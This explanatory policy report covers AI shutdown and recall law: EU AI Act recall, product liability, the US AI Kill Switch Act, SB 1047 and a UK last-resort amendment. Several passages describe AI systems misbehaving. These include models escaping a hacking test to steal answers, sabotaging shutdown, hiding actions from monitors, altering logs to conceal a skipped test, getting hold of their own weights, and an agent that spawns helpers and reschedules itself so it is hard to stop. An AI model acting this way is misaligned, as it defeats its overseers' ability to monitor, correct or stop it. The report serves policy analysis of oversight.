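Many recruitment tools depend on a model that another company trained. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between the providers of such models, the companies that fine-tune them, the integrators that build them into products, and the deployers. The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from the systems built on them.

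Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the availability of its model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Despite the word "request", a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

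The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a recall would most naturally mean that the developer stops answering requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Every recruitment tool built on the model would fail at once, including those that complied with the Act. If a developer has licensed the weights to companies, a recall could mean refusing to renew the licences and demanding that the companies delete their copies. If the weights are open, a recall could not remove copies that people had already saved, as with WizardLM-2.

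EU legislators seem to recognise this limit. In July 2026 they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that if people get around a system's safeguards, the corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released it, for example as open source. Under the recital, a provider that keeps effective control, for instance through a website, should do more monitoring. The recital concerns only these bans, but the Commission might reason similarly about recalling an open-weight model. If so, a developer that gives up control would have less to do after release than one that keeps it.

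A company that depends on someone else's model has little say in a recall. It can complain that the model's provider has broken the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint might help a recruitment company whose supplier withholds technical documentation, but it would not keep the company's tool running during a recall.

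### Which duties are in force

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that created these bans, also delayed much of the Act. Legislators said this was mainly because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among eight changes it advises companies to prioritise.

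| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most outright bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Authorities' power to order a recall (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's power to request the recall of a model (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stop control, corrective action, suspension by deployers and change of provider, for recruitment and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
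| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, authorities can order a recall but cannot yet enforce the AI Act's high-risk duties. They could act against a recruitment tool that infers emotions from applicants' faces, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since 2025 and that ban probably covers job interviews. They could not yet order a recall just because a tool had no stop button. The Commission can already request the recall of a general-purpose model. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act and similar proposals are still bills.

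The 2026 changes moved robots that count as machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including human oversight, into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

Some recruitment tools may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design after that date without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. If the software company had launched its tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the Act would not have required it to include a stop control. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

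Suppliers change most hosted AI tools often, so those tools will probably lose this exemption fairly soon. A copy installed on an employer's server and left unchanged could keep it for years, so the exemption may last longest for the copies that are hardest to recall. The exemption also gives a provider some reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer.

### Product liability and control over updates

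The AI Act can force a company to stop a system, but an injured person who wants compensation needs a different law, mainly the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

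The directive treats software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals classify the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. An individual can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

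This would rarely help a rejected job applicant, whose loss is a salary and who would have to rely on discrimination law instead. It would help the patient in the earlier example, whose brain bleed a hospital's model missed. The supplier cannot use its contract with the hospital to exclude the patient's claim. If the defect lay in an underlying model that another company trained, that company could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

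A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a short guide, explains that control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else. A supplier would therefore still be liable if it could have fixed the hospital's model but did not.

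Suppose a supplier sells the scan-reading model to two hospitals in January 2027. One gets a copy that the supplier cannot change, and the other gets a copy that it can update.

| Situation | Fixed copy | Updatable copy |
|---|---|---|
| The model had a discoverable fault when sold | Liable | Liable |
| Nobody could have discovered the fault in 2027, but research revealed it in 2029, before the injury | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
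| The model became unsafe for lack of an update | Probably not liable | Liable, unless the hospital failed to install an update it was given |
| Time limit for most claims | 10 years from sale | 10 years from sale, or from the last substantial modification |

Anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. EUbusiness presents this as a rule for repaired and upgraded goods, but it would also cover a company that retrained the scan reader and sold it to other hospitals. The AI Act similarly makes such a company the provider. The original manufacturer may still be liable for any defect that existed before the modification.

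### Whether liability discourages remote shutdown

On its face, the directive favors a supplier that sells a fixed copy and keeps no control over it. The supplier's knowledge is judged as of the sale, and there are no updates for it to neglect. A company with a small legal budget might find that attractive, but it would then have no remote means of stopping a faulty model.

The saving is probably small for AI. A fixed model does not wear out. If it misses a certain kind of bleed in 2029, it would almost certainly have missed it in 2027, so the fault was there at sale. The supplier escapes liability only if nobody could have found the fault at the time, and a hospital's lawyers would argue that better testing would have revealed it.

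Being able to stop the model can also reduce what the supplier has to pay. Suppose the fault injures two patients a month across all the hospitals that use the model. A supplier that can stop every copy within a week might face one more claim, while one that takes six months to reach every hospital by letter could face a dozen.

A supplier can also have an off switch without controlling updates. An expiring licence that only permits the model to run does not obviously give the supplier the "ability to supply software updates". In practice, though, a supplier that can deliver a new licence every night can usually deliver a new version of the model too, and a court might not be sympathetic to a supplier that deliberately avoided doing so.

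The greater legal risk comes from stopping a system wrongly. If a smart insulin pump, one of the AESIA guideline's examples, stopped because its licence server had crashed, and the patient became seriously ill, the patient could argue that the pump was defective. The directive covers connected digital services that a product needs to function, and a licence server seems to be one. A supplier that adds a remote shutdown to a medical product therefore takes on a liability that the seller of a fixed copy does not have.

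This should discourage crude shutdowns more than shutdowns in general. A pump that fell back to a safe basic dose and sounded an alarm would expose its maker to much less risk than one that just stopped working. A recall may also count against the supplier, because courts must consider it when deciding whether a product was defective. According to the directive's recitals, however, a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness.

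Other EU laws give suppliers reasons to keep control. According to a recital in the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, manufacturers can be liable for a lack of security updates. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must be able to correct or recall it. The maker of a hospital's scan reader is therefore unlikely to give up its access just to reduce its liability. A supplier of a lower-risk program that runs entirely offline has fewer reasons to keep access, and some of these suppliers may respond to the directive by selling copies that they can't update or stop.

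## The AI Kill Switch Act and similar proposals

Unlike the EU's rules, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would expressly require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It had not become law by early December.

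Two days before the bill appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Semafor reported that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. The sponsors also cited the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

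### Which companies the bill covers

The US House of Representatives bill *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two financial tests, and a company must meet both. Developing the AI system must have used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also operate the system (or a product that incorporates it), offer it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

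The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Suppose a developer launches a model in June 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill would not cover this one until January 2028, because the developer earned nothing from it in 2026. On that reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June 2026 either. A court might instead treat all versions of Claude as one technology. DHS could also settle the question, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

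### What a company must be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop running the model, cut off users' access, and shut the system down. It would also need to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS had identified as risky, whether the risk was a serious incident or only a breach of the law or the company's terms of service.

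The bill's text does not require shutdown mechanisms to be built into models, although TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes it that way. Control over customers' accounts and the servers would probably be enough for a hosted model. Anthropic used both kinds of control in June, so this part of the bill would place little burden on the big hosted services.

DHS would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident:

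- slowing the model down, or limiting users' access or its computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

Disabling a capability or substituting an earlier version would be an override, not a shutdown. The bill would only require DHS to consider the graduated framework, although Lieu's office describes the bill as establishing it.

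The bill doesn't require companies to test their shutdown capability, though DHS could add that requirement in its rules. The compulsory rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but the voluntary standards for shutting down a system aren't due until 180 days after, so companies would have to comply before seeing the government's advice on how to do so.

### What would trigger an order

DHS could order a shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

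- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

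Only one of these requires harm. If a coding agent skipped a test and altered a log to hide this from the program monitoring it, DHS could treat that as concealment even if the software worked perfectly. DHS could not use the emergency power on a model that seemed about to cause a disaster but had not yet done any of these things.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it is doubtful that it would have covered either event its sponsors cite. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak in a test, and the government published no evidence that anyone had used it elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt about the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that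 a test ends once the model escapes. But DHS would still have to show that the bill covers a model that was not yet for sale.

### Orders, appeals and fines

The secretary of homeland security would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The required action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, with an on-site inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

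The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the request would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

These provisions give customers no appeal. A company in Legion LegalTech's position, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would need another legal basis for a lawsuit. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting one. Members of Congress had questioned the same gap in the June order.

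Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so violating an emergency order for one day could cost it about two weeks of that revenue. But a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency, if it fixed the switch by that deadline.

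Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, a deadline better suited to an investigation than to an emergency response. DHS would presumably learn of the worst incidents sooner, from the news or the victims.

### Copies that other people run

The bill has no specific rule for copies outside the company's control. The company must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean every copy of its model or only those it runs itself.

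The bill is easiest to apply to hosts. A cloud company that runs Claude and sells access to it could itself be a covered company if it earned $500 million from the model. If the host earned less, DHS could order Anthropic to stop the model, and Anthropic would ask the host to switch it off, as it asked AWS to do in June. This works less well for an open model with many hosts. If six hosts each earned $400 million from the same model, the bill would cover none of them, despite combined sales of $2.4 billion.

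The bill is harder to apply to licensed copies. On the broad reading, Google would have to be able to stop Gemini on a disconnected server in a defence ministry, probably by using a licence that expires. Anthropic would be in an even more awkward position with Claude Gov, because it would have to build in a way to stop the model on military networks after the D.C. Circuit had adopted a definition of supply chain risk that seems to cover a supplier able to cut off the Pentagon. The narrow reading is more likely, because a company comes under the bill by offering access through an interface or a hosted service. On that reading, a supplier could sell an installed copy with no off switch.

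A company that retrained someone else's model and sold access to it could also be covered, but the bill does not specify whether the cost of the computing used to develop the original model counts towards the $100 million. The original developer could not stop the modified version if it ran on the other company's machines.

A download page for open weights does not look much like a hosted service. A developer that also sold access to its model would have to be able to shut down its own service, but the downloaded copies would keep running. The bill mentions how companies release weights only in the list of factors that DHS must consider when it updates the definitions. DHS might use those updates to require that every covered model be stoppable wherever it runs, which would in effect ban big companies from publishing their most expensive models. Lieu does not seem to be aiming for that. In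 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he argues that the bill is urgent because of what "advanced closed-weight models" are already doing.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training of a model, and stopping the model and any derivatives where the developer controlled them. A developer would not have had to shut down a downloaded copy or one that a customer ran independently.

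The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers needed the shutdown capability before training began, so the duty would have covered a model under internal testing, like the one that broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047 also applied to companies that rented out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. This might have stopped a copy that the developer could not reach, but only if it ran on a rented cluster rather than the customer's own machines.

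Lieu's bill is stronger than California's SB 1047 in that it would let a federal agency order a shutdown quickly. Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general would have had to go to court.

### Other American bills, and the outlook in December

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler requirement in the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to include a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the mandate was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan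 committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Because a single objection can block a unanimous consent request, the outcome is weak evidence of how the full Senate would vote.

Paul's objection would be weaker against Lieu's bill, because the bill's two tests would exclude nearly all medical software companies. But a prescription checker built on a covered model would stop working if DHS shut down that model.

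The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government intervene earlier. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That could cover an unreleased model, and the government would not have to wait for an incident. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas. Lieu objects to this because he wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

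On 26 November Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He hopes to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but that looks unlikely. If it fails, he would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where his position will be stronger because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their leadership. The president may be a greater obstacle, as he has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

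### Britain's proposed "last-resort" power

The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the text of an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. The amendment would have let ministers take a power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the system had helped cause a security failure posing a catastrophic risk.

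The amendment was more practical than the American bill in several ways. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, hold regular emergency exercises, and follow a set process before reopening. The minister would have had to use secure communication channels and report to Parliament within seven days. The High Court could have cancelled the action taken against an operator or ordered compensation.

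Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the amendment. Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that it would also help if someone were developing a superintelligent AI in Britain. That seems doubtful, because the amendment covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, and an unreleased model would usually be available to neither.

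The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June without voting on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists votes that day on other proposals, including one for a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology, which lost by 77 votes to 255. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again in the House of Lords.

The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. A British order to a data centre in Slough would indeed do nothing about a model running in Virginia, but that is a weak reason to refuse a power over British data centres, which would be useful even if it didn't reach abroad.

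However, the power would not have protected British companies from a foreign shutdown. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that these companies should rely less on foreign technology.

In October the government introduced its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

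| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop the system | Companies selling access to the largest models | Developers of the largest models, and operators of large computing clusters | Data centres |
| Who can order it | DHS | A court | A minister |
| Models not yet released | Probably not covered | Covered from the start of training | Mostly not covered |
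| Copies outside the developer's control | Unclear | No duty on the developer | Covered if they run in a UK data centre and are widely available |
| Compensation for a wrongful order | Not provided for | Not provided for | The High Court could order it |

### What a compulsory switch would add

Supporters argue that no American law guarantees that a company can stop its own model. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring this ability, though that support does not necessarily extend to DHS's power to order a shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects companies that have them to win more customers.

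Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also opposed the June export order, expects little benefit from the Act. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough against a hacking attack. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. Newsom also warned of a false sense of security when he vetoed SB 1047. The risk seems real for a rule that lets a company declare that it has a switch without testing it. Regular exercises like those in the British amendment would reduce that risk.

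Reason also compares the bill to the approvals and paperwork that it blames for holding back commercial drones in America. The comparison is weak because the bill would not require a company to get DHS's permission to release a model.

### Dependent services and political abuse

A shutdown order would also affect customers who had nothing to do with the incident. Suppose a delivery company's agent starts breaking into other companies' networks, and the same model sorts emergency calls for 30 ambulance services. If the delivery company's instructions caused the problem, suspending its account would fix it. If the fault is in the model itself, the ambulance services may be at risk too, but switching them off without warning could kill people. Moving them to an earlier version of the model would probably be the best choice, provided the supplier still ran one and the ambulance services had tested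 it.

The bill mentions such a fallback and directs DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But the test for an emergency order is whether the action is proportionate to the incident, and the bill doesn't expressly require DHS to weigh how the shutdown itself would affect the ambulance services. Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

A government could also use the power to punish a company, because the definition of an incident is broad. Any successful jailbreak makes a model do something its developer did not intend, so an unfriendly secretary might describe ordinary misuse as a loss of control. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this fear plausible. A company could challenge the shutdown in court, but the model would stay off while the judges considered the case.

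Lieu's bill does not limit the government's export-control powers. Supporters can argue that a statute with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would be better than another shutdown under export law, but an administration that could not prove an incident could still send another letter from the Commerce Department. The bill would therefore improve the process only when officials chose to use it. To replace the method used in June, Congress would also have to restrict the use of export controls against ordinary users.

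### Attackers and scattered agents

A kill switch could attract attackers who want to disrupt the services that depend on a model. For hosted models, the bill would probably add little to this risk, because suppliers can already switch their models off and have to guard that ability. The company's staff would carry out DHS's shutdown orders, and DHS would not have direct control of the switch.

An order could also be forged. If a convincing message that appeared to come from DHS arrived late on a Friday and threatened penalties of $20 million a day, an employee might act before checking it. The British amendment's secure channels would help prevent this. Copies installed on customers' machines would be more exposed, because a supplier that had never had remote access to them would have to create a way in, which a thief might find. An expiring licence would be safer than a stop signal, for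 the same reason as with AI chips.

Stopping an agent can be harder than stopping a model. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries it out, often by running other programs. Suppose a company's agent is moving a database. It has started 12 helper programs on a rented cloud server, scheduled itself to restart every hour, and created a new access key. At 2:10 pm an engineer notices that the agent is deleting the wrong records and stops it on the company's own server. The 12 helpers continue deleting records, and at 3 pm the agent starts again.

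The engineer would also have to cancel the schedule, revoke the key and stop the rented server. Doing this quickly would require a list of everything the agent had started. If the agent uses a hosted model, the supplier can help by suspending the account, so that neither the agent nor its helpers could get new decisions from the model, wherever they were running. But simple programs that no longer needed the model would keep running, and an agent with a second account at another supplier might switch models. An order to one company under the AI Kill Switch Act would have the same limits.

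The worst case is a model that copies itself to computers its developer does not control. Semafor notes that models have already been caught trying to do this, as well as hiding their motives and disabling the switch. If a model gained unauthorised access to its own weights, that would count as a loss of control under the bill, so DHS could order the developer to act. By then the developer might be able to switch off only its own copy. DHS would have to find whoever was hosting the stolen copy, who might be abroad and unaware of what they were running. The search would be easier for a very large model, because few places have enough chips to run one.
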